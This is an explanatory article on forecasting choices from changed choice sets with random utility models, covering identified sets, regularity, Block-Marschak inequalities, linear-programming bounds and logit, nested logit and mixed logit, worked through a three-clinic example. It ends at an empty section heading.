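# Random utility models and statistical models without utility maximisation as ways to predict choices from changed choice sets

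## Predicting choices from options people have not yet been offered

Discrete choice analysis studies how people choose one option from a limited list, such as a way of getting to work, a hospital or a brand of cereal. It is often used to forecast choices. A transport agency may want to know how many commuters would ride a rail line that has not been built. A health authority may want to know where patients will go after a hospital closes, and a competition regulator may ask a similar question about shoppers before deciding whether to let two supermarket chains merge. Each has records of what people chose from one list and needs to predict what they would choose from another.

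A *choice set* is the list of options open to a person on one occasion, including "none of these" where people can decline them all. The *choice probability* of an option is the share of a population that picks it from a given choice set or, for a single person, the chance of picking it. This probability depends on the choice set as well as the option. For example, driving has a different share of commuting trips in a city with buses than in a city with buses and trains. A *counterfactual choice set* is one for which somebody wants a forecast but nobody has observed any choices. Scheid, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling*, give the example of a streaming service that is considering adding new titles. The service knows what people watch from its current catalogue and wants to predict what they would watch from the larger one.

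A town has three clinics, A, B and C. Half the patients use A, 30 percent use B and 20 percent use C. Then C closes. A and B are unchanged, and the same patients all still need a clinic. The difficulty is predicting how C's patients will divide between A and B.

The visit records can't be used to predict where C's patients will go after it closes. Two towns could both have the 50, 30, 20 split, with A as the second choice of all C's patients in the first town and B in the second. Their records from before the closure would be identical, however many years of them the authority collected. After the closure, the first town could split 70 to 30 and the second 50 to 50, and the assumption that people maximise utility also allows any split in between.

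The missing quantity is the *diversion ratio*, the share of a removed option's choosers who move to a particular remaining option. Suppose D is the diversion ratio from C to A. If the patients of A and B stay where they are, A's new share is 0.50 + 0.20 × D. If D is 0.75, A ends up with 65 percent and B with 35 percent. The calculation is wrong when closing C also leads patients of A or B to change their choice, and researchers disagree about how often this happens.

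Researchers can sometimes observe diversion ratios directly. In *Demand Estimation with Text and Image Data*, Compiani, Morozov and Seiler (2025) asked 9,265 people to make a hypothetical choice among ten books, then to choose again from the nine they had not picked. Among people who first picked *Dopamine Detox*, a self-help title, 35.3 percent moved to *Don't Believe Everything You Think* and 24.9 percent to *The Art of Letting Go*, the other two self-help books on the list. Among people who first picked the mystery novel *Please Tell Me*, only 8.8 percent moved to *Don't Believe Everything You Think*. The share of displaced readers a book picks up therefore depends on which book they lost, not only on its general popularity.

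### Five kinds of change

Removing an option is in one respect the easiest change to forecast, because people have already been offered everything that remains. The only unknown is what people will do when they lose their first choice, and there are ways to find out beforehand. *Diversion and the Use of Second-Choice Data* (Conlon, Mortimer and Sarkis, 2022) mentions the ranked lists that families submit in school choice, surveys that ask buyers of a Toyota Camry what they would have bought instead, and trials in which a website shows different search results to different customers.

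Nobody has yet chosen or rejected a newly added option, so the forecaster has to predict both how many people will take it and which of the old options they will leave. The economist Daniel McFadden recalled in Access Magazine that he looked for a test of this kind in the early 1970s and found one in BART, the electric rail system then under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. He described travel in terms of things people already trade off on the trips they make, such as the number of blocks to a stop and the minutes spent waiting, and assumed that they would trade them off in the same way once trains were running. James Heckman, another economist, said in *Interview with James Heckman* that McFadden and Richard Quandt had taught him by example that econometric models could forecast demand for goods nobody had experienced before.

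Far more often, the options stay the same and an attribute changes, such as when a fare goes up or a bus gets faster. Past variation in that attribute helps a lot with prediction, but mainly within the range already observed. Compiani and colleagues drew the price of each book at random from between $3 and $7, so their data contain plenty of evidence about a $6 book and none about a $20 one.

Raising a product's price drives away different customers from removing it altogether. A small increase loses only those who were already close to leaving, while removal also forces out loyal customers, who may have different second choices. Conlon and Mortimer (2021), in *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios*, work with a version of the diversion ratio based on prices, which is the fraction of customers leaving a product when its price rises who switch to a particular substitute. Using well-known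 data on car sales, they found that the share of departing customers who would buy none of the cars was about 30 percent lower when estimated from removal than from a small price change. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority wants to know what shoppers would do if prices rose, but it asks them what they would do if the store closed, because so few would switch over a small increase that it is hard to find enough of them in a survey.

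The way options are presented can change while the options and all their attributes stay the same. Compiani and colleagues shuffled the order of the books for each participant and found that people responded to a book's position as well as its price. McFadden gives the example of drivers, who are more sensitive to costs they pay on the spot, such as parking charges, than to indirect costs such as depreciation. A monthly bill for depreciation would therefore probably change how people travel, even if driving cost no more than before. A forecaster who describes each option only by its true costs and travel times would predict no change.

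Lastly, the people can change. The same three clinics may serve a town whose residents have grown older, or a new estate full of young families. This kind of change is easy to mistake for one of the others. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) deals with data in which different sorts of people get different menus, or choice sets. For example, an insurer sells in regions with different customers, a food-delivery platform serves neighbourhoods with different tastes, and some platforms pick the menu by predicting what the customer wants. If only a small part of the population sees a certain menu, and most of them choose A from it, the reason may be who they are rather than what else was on the menu. An analyst who compared towns that have a clinic C with towns that do not would have the same problem, because the towns' patients differ as well as their clinics.

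### Why new people are easier than new options

In *Econometric Causality* (2008), Heckman distinguishes three policy problems: evaluating a past intervention, predicting its effects on other people or at other times, and forecasting the effects of an intervention nobody has tried. He calls the third the most ambitious and says policy analysts have to solve it daily.

Suppose that 60 percent of patients under forty and 40 percent of older patients use clinic A, and that the town has equal numbers of each, which gives A its 50 percent. A neighbouring town has the same three clinics, but three quarters of its patients are over forty. The forecast for A there is 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 40, or 45 percent. Apart from the age mix, every number in that sum comes from choices that people actually made from the same set of clinics. The forecast may still be wrong, perhaps because older people in the neighbouring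 town are less likely to own a car and A is a long way out. The authority can correct that error with better records, by counting car owners separately and weighting again.

If C closes, only A and B remain. Nobody of any age, with or without a car, has chosen from that list, so there are no choice probabilities to weight. Dividing the patients into finer groups yields more probabilities only for the old set. Scheid and colleagues make the general point that a finite number of observed choice sets places a finite number of restrictions on the distribution of tastes in a population. If that distribution may take any shape, many different distributions will satisfy the restrictions but imply different choices from the new set. The *identified set* contains all the forecasts consistent with the data and the analyst's other assumptions.

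There are exceptions. Repainting clinic B creates a new option only in a trivial sense, and no weighting scheme can adjust for a population that has nothing in common with the one on record. Still, some evidence suggests that the distinction between new options and new populations matters in practice. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) studied how well models of the value people put on lotteries carry over from one domain to another, where a domain might be a group of subjects or a class of lotteries. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), a survey of this research, reports that the choice between types of model mattered for such transfers precisely when the test lotteries differed from those in the training data.

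The authority cannot solve this problem by setting aside some of its old records and checking whether it can predict them, because those records also come from the old choice set. Dominitz and Manski (2024) make a broader complaint about validation in machine learning, and want practitioners to face directly the possibility that the future will differ from the past. To predict choices from the new set, the analyst needs an assumption that connects it to the old one.

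### Two sources for the forecasting rule

One place to look for that assumption is in people's tastes. Suppose each person attaches a number to every option, its utility, which sums up how much they want it, and then takes the option with the highest number. The analyst never sees these numbers. In a *random utility model* they vary across people, or from one occasion to the next, and their distribution is the same whatever set is on offer. The choice probability of A from a set S is then the probability that A comes out on top:

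P(A | S) = Pr(U_A > U_j for every other option j in S)

*Partial Identification of Counterfactual Choice Probabilities* (Manski, 2007) describes how to forecast on this basis. The analyst uses the observed choice probabilities to learn what they can about the mix of types in the population, then works out what those types would choose in the new setting. For the clinics, the analyst removes C and determines whether A or B has the higher utility for each type of patient. If the analyst assumes that utilities follow one of the usual distributions, the forecast is a single number, as *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains, whereas Manski's weaker assumptions generally give a range.

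The other approach uses a *statistical model*, which here means any forecasting rule that is not derived from utility maximisation. Some of these rules are very simple. The authority could divide C's patients equally, which gives A 60 percent and B 40 percent, or it could find a similar town where a clinic closed and copy what happened there. The gravity model, which McFadden describes as the dominant tool of urban transport planning in 1970, is modelled on the physical equation for the attraction between two bodies. It makes the flow of travellers between two zones proportional to the size of the zones and inversely proportional to the travel time between them. Random forests and neural networks are more elaborate, and learn from many past choices how the features of people and options relate to the option chosen. *Choice modelling in the age of machine learning* (Van Cranenburgh, Wang and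 colleagues, 2021) describes the outlook behind such methods, which is that the process that generates choices is complex and partly unknowable, so the analyst judges a model by how accurately it predicts further data from the same process. The analyst must still decide how to handle a new choice set, and might delete C from the possible outputs and rescale the rest, or include the whole menu among the inputs and train on places where menus differ.

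Either approach can be the simpler one. The best-known random utility model, the multinomial logit, gives each option a score V and sets its choice probability to exp(V) divided by the sum of exp(V) over all options in the set. Van Cranenburgh and colleagues point out that machine learning uses the same formula under the name softmax. For the clinics, the logit forecasts 62.5 percent for A and 37.5 percent for B. Scaling up 50 and 30 until they add to 100 gives the same figures without any theory. Scheid and colleagues use a more complicated random utility model, in which the distribution of tastes can have any shape. The label "statistical" is also loose. Van Cranenburgh and colleagues doubt that there is a sharp line between theory-driven and data-driven models, and they count models based on regret as theory-driven, although these do not come from utility maximisation.

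The approaches get their rules from different sources, which can matter even when their forecasts agree. An analyst who gets 62.5 percent from a logit model assumes that what people think of A does not depend on whether C is open, and makes the same assumption when forecasting choices after a clinic D opens across the river. Scaling up the old shares also gives 62.5 percent, but this is a convention for closures, so the analyst still needs a rule for D.

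## What random utility maximisation assumes and what it rules out

When people choose from a list, only the order of their utilities matters. A patient whose utilities for clinics A, B and C are 10, 9 and 1 will make the same choices as one whose utilities are 3, 2 and 1, because both prefer A to B and B to C. Three clinics can be ranked in six ways: ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA, with the favourite written first. A random utility model of the town can therefore be described by six numbers, the shares of patients who hold each ranking. Saito (2019) proves in *Lecture Note on the Theory of Random Utility Models* that every random utility model over a finite list of options is equivalent to a distribution over rankings.

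If μ(r) is the share of people with ranking r, the choice probability of option i from the set S is

P(i | S) = the sum of μ(r) over every ranking r in which i comes above all the other options in S

With all three clinics open, A's share is μ(ABC) + μ(ACB). With only A and B open, it also includes μ(CAB), the share of patients who rank C first but prefer A to B. The formula also applies to one person whose ranking varies from day to day.

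Economists often write an option's utility as a fixed part plus a random part. Any random utility model over a finite list of options can take this form, as Im (2024) notes in slides on Tomasz Strzalecki's book *Stochastic Choice Theory*. This form restricts the forecasts only when the analyst picks a particular distribution for the random part, as in the logit.

### The same rankings for every choice set

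Utility maximisation has testable consequences here only if the distribution μ of rankings stays the same whatever the choice set. Suppose μ could change, and 50 percent of patients choose A from clinics A, B and C, but only 5 percent choose A after C closes. The analyst could fit both results by giving 50 percent of patients a ranking with A at the top in the first case and 5 percent in the second. The analyst could fit any choice data this way, so choices from one set would not help forecast choices from another.

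Keeping μ fixed is a strong empirical assumption. When C closes, its patients may lengthen the queue at A, and people who hate waiting will then rank A lower than before. The analyst can still keep μ fixed by treating A with a long queue as a different option from A with a short one. But the old records contain no choices from sets that include the slower A, so they support much weaker forecasts about it.

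People who face different choice sets must also have the same mix of rankings. Manski's method, as *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* describes it, requires people's preference types to be statistically independent of the choice sets they face. Assigning sets at random would ensure this. The analyst must also know which options each person had. If clinic A had stopped taking new patients, someone who went to B may well have preferred A, and if B was the only clinic open to them, their choice is no evidence about their tastes.

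### What would refute the model

Anyone who picks A from {A, B, C} ranks it above both B and C. They therefore rank it above B, and will pick it from {A, B} too. The people who choose A from the smaller set include everyone who chose it from the larger one, so A's share cannot be lower in the smaller set. The same argument works for any option i and any two sets S and T, where T contains everything in S:

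P(i | S) ≥ P(i | T)

This is *regularity*. Read in the other direction, it means that adding an option never raises the choice probability of an option already there.

Half the town's patients used clinic A when A, B and C were all open. If 45 percent of the same patients used A after C closed, with A and B unchanged, no distribution over the six possible rankings of the clinics could account for both figures. The random utility model would be wrong, although in a sample of a hundred patients a five-point fall could easily be chance. Experimenters have produced such violations of regularity, for instance by adding a decoy to a list of options.

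When there are only three options in all, regularity is the whole content of the model. Block and Marschak (1959), in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, showed that any choice probabilities that satisfy it come from some distribution over rankings. With four options this is no longer true. Suppose a town has four clinics and researchers somehow observe choices from every possible set, with these results:

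| Clinics open | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any two | 50% each, for the two that are open | | | |
| A, B, C | 40% | 30% | 30% | |
| A, B, D | 40% | 30% | | 30% |
| A, C, D | 33.3% | | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| B, C, D | | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| All four | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Regularity holds throughout, because every share falls as the set grows, but random utility maximisation rules out the shares for A. When only A and B are open, opening C lowers A's share by 10 points, and opening D instead also lowers it by 10 points. Anyone who leaves A when C and D both open must prefer at least one of them to A, and would have left when that clinic opened alone. Opening both can therefore lower A's share by at most 20 points, but here it falls by 25.

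The general condition uses a quantity known as a Block-Marschak polynomial:

K(i, S) = the sum, over every set T that contains S, of (−1)^n × P(i | T)

where n is the number of options in T that are not in S. In a random utility model this can never be negative. For clinic A and the set {A, B}, it is

P(A | AB) − P(A | ABC) − P(A | ABD) + P(A | ABCD) = 50 − 40 − 40 + 25 = −5 percent

Saito shows that K(i, S) is the share of people who rank everything outside S above i, and i above everything else in S. The share of the town that prefers both C and D to A, and A to B, would therefore have to be minus 5 percent, which is impossible.

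Block and Marschak proved that these inequalities hold in every random utility model. In 1978 Jean-Claude Falmagne proved the converse, that if the choice probabilities from every set satisfy all the inequalities, some distribution over rankings generates them. To see why, imagine each person crossing options off the full list, starting with their favourite. K(i, S) is the share who reach exactly the set S and cross off i next. The polynomials balance at every set, meaning that the total arriving equals the total leaving, so *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) treats them as a flow through a network. If no flow is negative, the total can be split into paths from the full list to the empty set, and each path is a ranking.

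Falmagne's theorem requires data on choices from every subset, which almost nobody has. *Axiomatization of Random Utility Model with Unobservable Alternatives* (2023) shows that non-negative polynomials are not enough when data are incomplete, and derives the extra inequalities needed. An older condition, due to McFadden and the economist Marcel Richter, avoids the polynomials, and *Revealed Stochastic Preference* (Stoye, 2018) gives a one-paragraph proof that it is equivalent to the model. For any list of choices from stated sets, the probabilities must add up to no more than the largest number of those choices that a single ranking could produce. For example, no ranking leads a patient to choose A from {A, B, C} and B from {A, B}, so those two probabilities can sum to at most 1. If A fell from 50 to 45 percent after the closure, they would sum to 0.50 + 0.55 = 1.05.

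Data that pass all these tests may still include people who do not maximise any stable utility. Suppose 10 percent of the town uses A while C is open but switches to B when C closes, and another 15 percent moves from C to A. A's share rises from 50 to 55 percent, so the town still satisfies regularity. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (Caliari and Petri, 2024) shows that the polynomials of a mixed population are the weighted average of those of its parts. A large enough majority of utility maximisers can therefore hide a minority who are not. This matters for forecasting because the minority may respond differently to the next change.

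Passing the tests also does not reveal which rankings people hold. Im gives an example that can be applied to four clinics. In one town, half the patients rank them ABCD and half BADC. In another, half rank them ABDC and half BACD. Both towns produce identical choice probabilities from every possible set, so the difference does not matter for predicting shares after a closure. It does matter for finding out whether the patients who prefer A to B also prefer C to D, since all of them do in the first town and none do in the second. Sher, Fox and colleagues (2011) found in *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings Over Discrete Choices* that assuming everybody prefers more of a desirable characteristic does not generally remove this kind of ambiguity.

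### How little it predicts

As the two-town example implied, the identified set for A's share after C closes runs from 50 to 70 percent. Utility maximisation gives no reason to prefer the middle of that range to either end. It also gives no reason to prefer the logit forecast to an equal split of C's patients.

Random utility maximisation allows a wider range of outcomes when a change disrupts a larger share of choices. Suppose clinics A, B, C and D have 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of patients, and C and D both close. The model doesn't determine how the patients of C and D will divide between A and B, so A can end up with anything from 40 to 70 percent.

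Now suppose D had closed once before, for repairs, and during that time A, B and C had shares of 45, 33 and 22 percent. If C now closes as well, only C's 22 percent has to move, so A's share lies between 45 and 67 percent. The identified set is now 22 points wide, down from 30.

If C had also closed for a while, with D open, the authority could predict the shares much more precisely. Suppose the shares during that closure were 52 percent for A, 36 for B and 12 for D. Regularity puts A between 52 and 64 percent when only A and B remain, because A's share must be at least 52 and B's at least 36. The Block-Marschak inequalities narrow this range to between 57 and 61, because they require at least 45 + 52 − 40, or 57 percent, for A and at least 33 + 36 − 30, or 39, for B. The temporary closures in effect reveal the second choices of almost all of C's and D's patients. It remains unknown only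 how the 4 percent of the town whose first two choices are C and D, in either order, would split between A and B.

Predicting the effect of adding an option is much harder. If a clinic D opens in the town where A, B and C have 50, 30 and 20 percent of patients, regularity implies that none of those shares can rise. But any patient might rank D first, so D could attract nobody, the whole town, or any mix of the other clinics' patients, such as all of A's and none of B's.

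A forecaster can narrow the range of possible forecasts by describing the new clinic through attributes it shares with the old ones, as McFadden did for trains. Manski works through a version in which utility is linear in such attributes, with no restriction on how the weights vary across people. That can be a very strong assumption. If a new clinic were halfway between A and B on every attribute, each patient's utility from it would be halfway between their utilities from A and B. No patient could strictly prefer it to both, so it would attract nobody. Many people would doubt that forecast because it assumes linearity and omits unmeasured attributes. Utility maximisation alone permits any share for the new clinic.

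### Computing the range

Working out an identified set by hand soon becomes impractical. Ten options have 3,628,800 possible rankings, and the observed sets may overlap in complicated ways. Manski's solution was to treat the problem as a *linear programme*, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum subject to linear restrictions. The unknowns are the shares of the population with each ranking. For the three clinics, the upper end of the forecast for A is the solution to this problem:

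maximise μ(ABC) + μ(ACB) + μ(CAB)

subject to

μ(ABC) + μ(ACB) = 0.5

μ(BAC) + μ(BCA) = 0.3

μ(CAB) + μ(CBA) = 0.2

with no share below zero. The answer is 0.7, which requires all of C's patients to have the ranking CAB. Minimising the same sum gives 0.5. Every value in between is possible as well, because a mixture of two populations that both fit the data also fits the data. Each further choice set that researchers observe adds more equations, and if no set of shares satisfies all of them, the data have refuted the model.

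Kitamura and Stoye (2019), in *Nonparametric Counterfactuals in Random Utility Models*, extend the method to household budgets. A household at given prices can buy any of infinitely many combinations of goods, so the analyst cannot list every ranking. They divide each budget into patches by which combinations the household could also have afforded at the other sets of prices. Choices from the same patch carry the same information about preferences, so the analyst needs only a finite number of types, each defined by the patch it picks from every budget. To forecast spending at new prices, the analyst adds the new budget to the list, redraws the patches and solves the programme again. The data come from different households at different times, so the method assumes that preferences have the same distribution each time.

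Kitamura and Stoye also point out that joint forecasts can be much tighter than separate ones. In the town where clinics A, B, C and D have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, A would have between 40 and 50 percent after D closed, and between 40 and 70 percent after both C and D closed. Separately, those ranges would allow A's share to fall from 50 to 40 percent when C closed after D. A joint forecast rules this out because it must use the same rankings for both closures.

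*Nonparametric Estimates of Demand in the California Health Insurance Exchange* (Tebaldi, Torgovitsky and Yang, 2023) uses the method to forecast choices in a real market, where low-income adults choose between four tiers of health insurance and no insurance. It uses records from 2014 and compares people of similar age and income who faced different premiums. Each distinct list of premiums counts as a choice set, and the number of types grows so fast with the number of lists that Manski's approach was unworkable without another assumption. Tebaldi and colleagues assumed that each person has a money value for every plan and picks the one with the largest value minus its premium. Under this assumption, if all premiums rise by $10, a person may keep their plan or give up insurance, but will not switch to a different plan. The assumption rules out many types but lets the distribution of values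 take any shape.

Cutting subsidies by $10 a month would reduce the proportion of these adults with coverage, initially 28 percent, by between 1.8 and 6.7 percent. Logit, probit and mixed logit models of the same choices gave estimates between 2.5 and 3.5 percent. Much of their apparent precision comes from the assumed shape of the distribution, and declines nearly twice as large also fit the data. The cut could save between $207 million and $602 million of public money a year.

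Tebaldi and colleagues estimate the annual loss to consumers from the same cut more narrowly, at between $62 million and $74 million. Someone who keeps their plan loses exactly $10 a month, and someone who drops it loses no more than that, so the total does not depend much on how many people leave. If the Silver plans were removed altogether, they estimate that consumers would lose at least $12 million a year, but they could not set an upper limit because premiums had never risen far enough to show how much the keenest buyers would pay. Mixed logit estimates of this loss ranged from $149 million to $292 million, depending on which tastes the analyst allowed to vary. All these forecasts assume that insurers would not change their decisions, which is unlikely if a whole tier disappeared.

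Scheid and colleagues (July 2026) allow infinitely many types, such as every possible combination of weights on an option's attributes. The analyst specifies how a person of each type chooses, for instance with a logit formula, but leaves the mix of types unrestricted. Replacing the continuous range of tastes with a grid of selected types can make the identified set look narrower than it is. Scheid and colleagues prove that a small number of types is enough if the analyst can choose which ones. With r separate restrictions from the observed choice probabilities, every forecast in the identified set comes from some population with at most r + 2 types.

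They also deal with sampling error, using the *dual* of the linear programme, a companion problem whose solution gives how much each end of the range moves when an observed share changes. In the three-clinic town, the upper limit for A is 100 percent minus B's observed share, so overstating B by one point makes that limit one point too low. The lower limit of 57 percent in the four-clinic example combines three shares (45 + 52 − 40). If each share came from a separate sample and had a standard error of one point, the limit would have a standard error of about 1.7 points. Combining more choice sets can therefore narrow the identified set while making its ends harder to estimate. Scheid and colleagues give conditions under which the estimated ends are approximately normally distributed in large samples, so an analyst can attach a margin of error to each.

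The same calculations can help plan an experiment. A streaming service could vary which titles different customers see, choosing catalogues that would narrow the range for the forecast it cares about. Temporarily hiding titles can be very informative about removals, as the two clinic closures were, but it helps much less with predicting choices when the service adds a title it has not yet acquired.

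## How logit, nested logit and mixed logit turn assumptions into a forecast

When clinic C closes in the town where A, B and C have 50, 30 and 20 percent of patients, utility maximisation alone is consistent with A getting any share from 50 to 70 percent. A health authority usually wants one number, so analysts assume that utilities follow a particular distribution. Several popular distributions fit the town's records perfectly but give different forecasts.

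### Multinomial logit

The multinomial logit writes the utility of option i as V_i + ε_i, where V_i is the same for everybody and the error ε_i varies from person to person. It assumes that the errors for different options are independent and that each follows the type I extreme-value distribution, also known as the Gumbel:

Pr(ε_i ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x))

Statisticians use extreme-value distributions to describe maxima, such as a river's highest level each year. Choice modellers use this one because it makes the algebra easy. The largest of several utilities with Gumbel errors also has a Gumbel error, and its fixed part is the logarithm of the sum of their exp(V) terms. A patient picks A if U_A exceeds the larger of U_B and U_C, so the analyst has only two Gumbel variables to compare. The chance that one with fixed part v exceeds another with fixed part w is exp(v) / (exp(v) + exp(w)). Replacing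 v with V_A and w with ln(exp(V_B) + exp(V_C)) gives the logit formula:

P(A | ABC) = exp(V_A) / (exp(V_A) + exp(V_B) + exp(V_C))

Researchers already used this formula when McFadden (1972) gave it a new justification in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2000) explains in *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* that psychologists had treated choice itself as random. McFadden instead assumed that each person always chooses their best option, and that the randomness reflects what the analyst doesn't know about them.

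Only differences in utility matter, so the analyst of the three clinics can set V_C to zero. To match the observed shares, V_A must then be ln(50/20), about 0.92, and V_B must be ln(30/20), about 0.41. The exponentials of the three utilities are 2.5, 1.5 and 1. When C closes, A's share becomes 2.5 / (2.5 + 1.5), or 62.5 percent.

Dividing the formula for A by the formula for B shows where this number comes from. The denominators cancel, leaving

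P(A | S) / P(B | S) = exp(V_A − V_B)

No other option appears on the right-hand side, so A has five patients for every three of B's whether or not C is open. This property is called the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, or IIA. Because of it, the logit forecast for a closure matches *proportional renormalisation*, which scales up the remaining shares by the same factor. IIA also fixes the diversion ratio from C to A at A's share divided by the combined share of all clinics except C, 0.50 / 0.80. This amounts to assuming that 12.5 percent of the town ranks the clinics CAB and 7.5 percent ranks them CBA.

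Gandhi and Nevo (2021), in *Empirical Models of Demand and Supply in Differentiated Products Industries*, consider a price increase for a BMW sedan. One would expect the buyers who leave to switch mainly to other luxury sedans. A logit instead predicts that they switch to all other cars in proportion to sales, so many of them choose a popular small car like the Honda Civic. Gandhi and Nevo accept that this may be roughly right in some industries, but they object that the logit produces this pattern whatever the data, so the pattern is not evidence about how car buyers behave.

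Jerry Hausman and McFadden proposed testing IIA by estimating the model twice, once with all the options and once with only some of them and the people who chose those. If IIA holds, the two sets of estimates should differ only by chance. The test requires richer data than the three clinics' overall shares, because two utilities can always reproduce those shares exactly.

### Red buses, blue buses and nests

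The Academy credits the economist Gérard Debreu with first pointing out, in 1960, what goes wrong when a new option closely resembles an old one. Bierlaire's *Nested logit* gives a version of the standard example, in which a car and a bus take equally long to reach work, travel time is the only measured attribute, and half the commuters use each. The city then paints some of its red buses blue. A logit with three options (car, red bus and blue bus) gives each one third, so the repainting alone cuts predicted car use from a half to a third and raises predicted bus use to two thirds.

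This mistake comes from treating the errors of the red and blue buses as independent. Those errors contain everything about buses that the analyst left out, such as fares, comfort and how often the buses run, which are the same for both colours. The Gumbel distribution does not cause the problem, because three options with equal V and independent errors from any single continuous distribution would each get a third, by symmetry.

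The *nested logit* allows for this by putting similar options together in a group, or nest. The analyst first treats the choice within the nest as an ordinary logit, and then treats the nest as a single option whose value is the expected utility of the best thing in it. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 describes how different the options in the nest are. The correlation between their utilities is 1 − λ². With the two buses in a nest, the car's share is

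P(car) = 1 / (1 + 2^λ)

If λ is 1, the errors are independent and the car gets one third, as in the logit. As λ approaches zero, the car's share approaches one half and each bus colour's share approaches a quarter. With λ at 0.5, the car gets only about 41 percent, almost nine points less than the half it had before the second bus colour was introduced, even though the utilities of the two buses have a correlation of 0.75.

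The forecast for the clinics depends on which two the analyst thinks are alike. All the models in this table reproduce the old shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent exactly.

| Clinics in the same nest | A's share after C closes, λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 62.5% | 56.4% | 50% |
| A and C | 62.5% | 66.4% | 70% |
| A and B | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |

Together, these nested logits cover the whole range of forecasts that utility maximisation allows. An analyst who groups C with B rules out any forecast for A above 62.5 percent before looking at the data.

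Bierlaire estimates λ from 2,544 choices among three kinds of flight: non-stop, one stop with the same airline, and one stop with a change of airline. He puts the two one-stop flights in a nest. Fares, journey times and legroom affect the value of that nest, and λ measures how strongly the choice between non-stop and one-stop flights responds to that value. The estimate is 0.53, and a statistical test rejects the ordinary logit (the statistic is 35.4, against a threshold of 3.84). A traveller who loses one of the one-stop flights is therefore more likely to take the other than the logit would predict. The clinic authority couldn't estimate λ this way from a single set of shares, because it has seen no change in what any clinic offers.

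With nested logit, the analyst must also decide in advance which options to group together. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, proposed giving the errors a joint normal distribution with correlations instead. They considered IIA "quite unrealistic in many choice situations". But Gandhi and Nevo note that the number of possible correlations grows with the square of the number of options. A probit for a hundred cereals would therefore need thousands of them unless the analyst imposed further structure.

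### Mixed logit

People who choose a BMW tend to like luxury cars more than other car buyers do, and they will still like them if the BMW is no longer available. A *mixed logit* represents this by letting tastes differ across the population and applying a separate logit to each kind of person.

Suppose the clinic town has two equal groups. In the first, 80 percent use A, 10 percent B and 10 percent C. In the second, the shares are 20, 50 and 30 percent. The overall shares are again 50, 30 and 20 percent. When C closes, a logit fitted to each group predicts that A's share rises to 80/90, or 88.9 percent, in the first group and to 20/70, or 28.6 percent, in the second. The average is 58.7 percent, nearly four points below the forecast from a single logit.

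The diversion ratio from C to A falls from 62.5 to about 44 percent because three quarters of C's patients belong to the second group, where most people who lose C go to B. IIA still holds within each group, since the ratio of A to B stays at 8 to 1 in the first and 2 to 5 in the second, but the ratio for the whole town falls from 1.67 to 1.42. Gandhi and Nevo warn that researchers often confuse IIA for individuals with IIA for market shares.

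If the groups are younger and older patients and the records include age, the authority can simply fit two logits. Usually some of the relevant differences are unrecorded, and the analyst has to estimate how tastes are distributed. The general formula is

P(i | S) = the average, over the distribution of β, of exp(β·x_i + c_i) / (sum over j in S of exp(β·x_j + c_j))

Here x_i lists the measured attributes of option i, β is one person's set of weights on them, and c_i is the *alternative-specific constant*, the part of the option's average appeal that those attributes do not explain. A model in this family closely resembles a nested logit when it includes membership of the nest as an attribute and lets people vary in how much they like it.

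### Why a good fit does not pick the forecast

McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, proved that mixed logits can approximate almost any random utility model. Their theorem requires that attributes and personal characteristics stay within bounded ranges, choice sets have a maximum size, utility changes continuously with the attributes, and people are never exactly indifferent between their best options. Under these conditions, for any tolerance, some mixed logit has choice probabilities within that tolerance of the true ones for every choice set and every kind of person covered. The proof approximates each person's utility with a polynomial in the attributes, then adds Gumbel errors so small that they rarely change a choice.

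Applied economists often cite the theorem as a reason to use mixed logit. It guarantees that some mixed logit would forecast the effect of closing C almost perfectly, but it doesn't show which one. Another town might have two equal groups with shares of (60, 5, 35) and (40, 55, 5). The totals are again 50, 30 and 20. After the closure A gets 67.2 percent, because most of C's patients come from the first group, which strongly prefers A to B. More extreme groups could bring the forecast arbitrarily close to 50 or 70 percent. With no restriction on the mix of tastes, the mixed logit therefore has the same 50 to 70 percent range as the random utility model it approximates.

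McFadden and Train acknowledged that their theorem does not show which family of taste distributions to use or how many terms are enough, and that the data may fail to identify the model's parameters. *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit* (2023) similarly describes the model's great flexibility as a reason it is hard to identify and estimate.

Analysts get a single number by restricting the distribution. Gandhi and Nevo report that applied work usually assumes that the unexplained part of each taste is normally distributed and independent of the others, which they call a strong assumption. Most models also make utility linear in a short list of attributes, which can rule out plausible behaviour. Linearity meant that nobody could prefer a new clinic halfway between A and B to both of them, and it restricts second choices in the same way. Suppose size is the only measured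 attribute and B is midway in size between A and C. Apart from the constants and errors, nobody can rank B last, so people who choose C for its size must have B as their second choice.

Chang, Narita and Saito (2022), in *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models*, show that a mixed logit generally needs at least as many attributes as there are options, minus one, to approximate every random utility model across a full range of choice sets. Studies of hospitals, cars or groceries often have dozens of options and a handful of attributes. Chang and colleagues looked at four DVDs described by their price and their number of helpful review votes. A mixed logit that was linear in those two attributes could not approximate 12 of the 24 possible rankings. Without alternative-specific constants, no such model could predict that more than 11.1 percent of customers would switch from the second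 DVD to the fourth when the second was withdrawn. Freely chosen constants remove that limit, but the model still cannot match some mixed populations.

Such mistakes could be expensive for a shop. Chang and colleagues imagine one that sells three products, with buying nothing as the fourth option, and has to drop either the first or the second. A quarter of its customers would buy nothing rather than accept a substitute for the second product. A manager using the linear model would expect at most 11.1 percent to do so, and might drop that product. Adding the square of each of the two attributes, and the two multiplied together, gives the model five attributes and makes every ranking possible. The model can then represent the customers who would leave, but the manager still needs data to find out how many there are.

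### Adding an option

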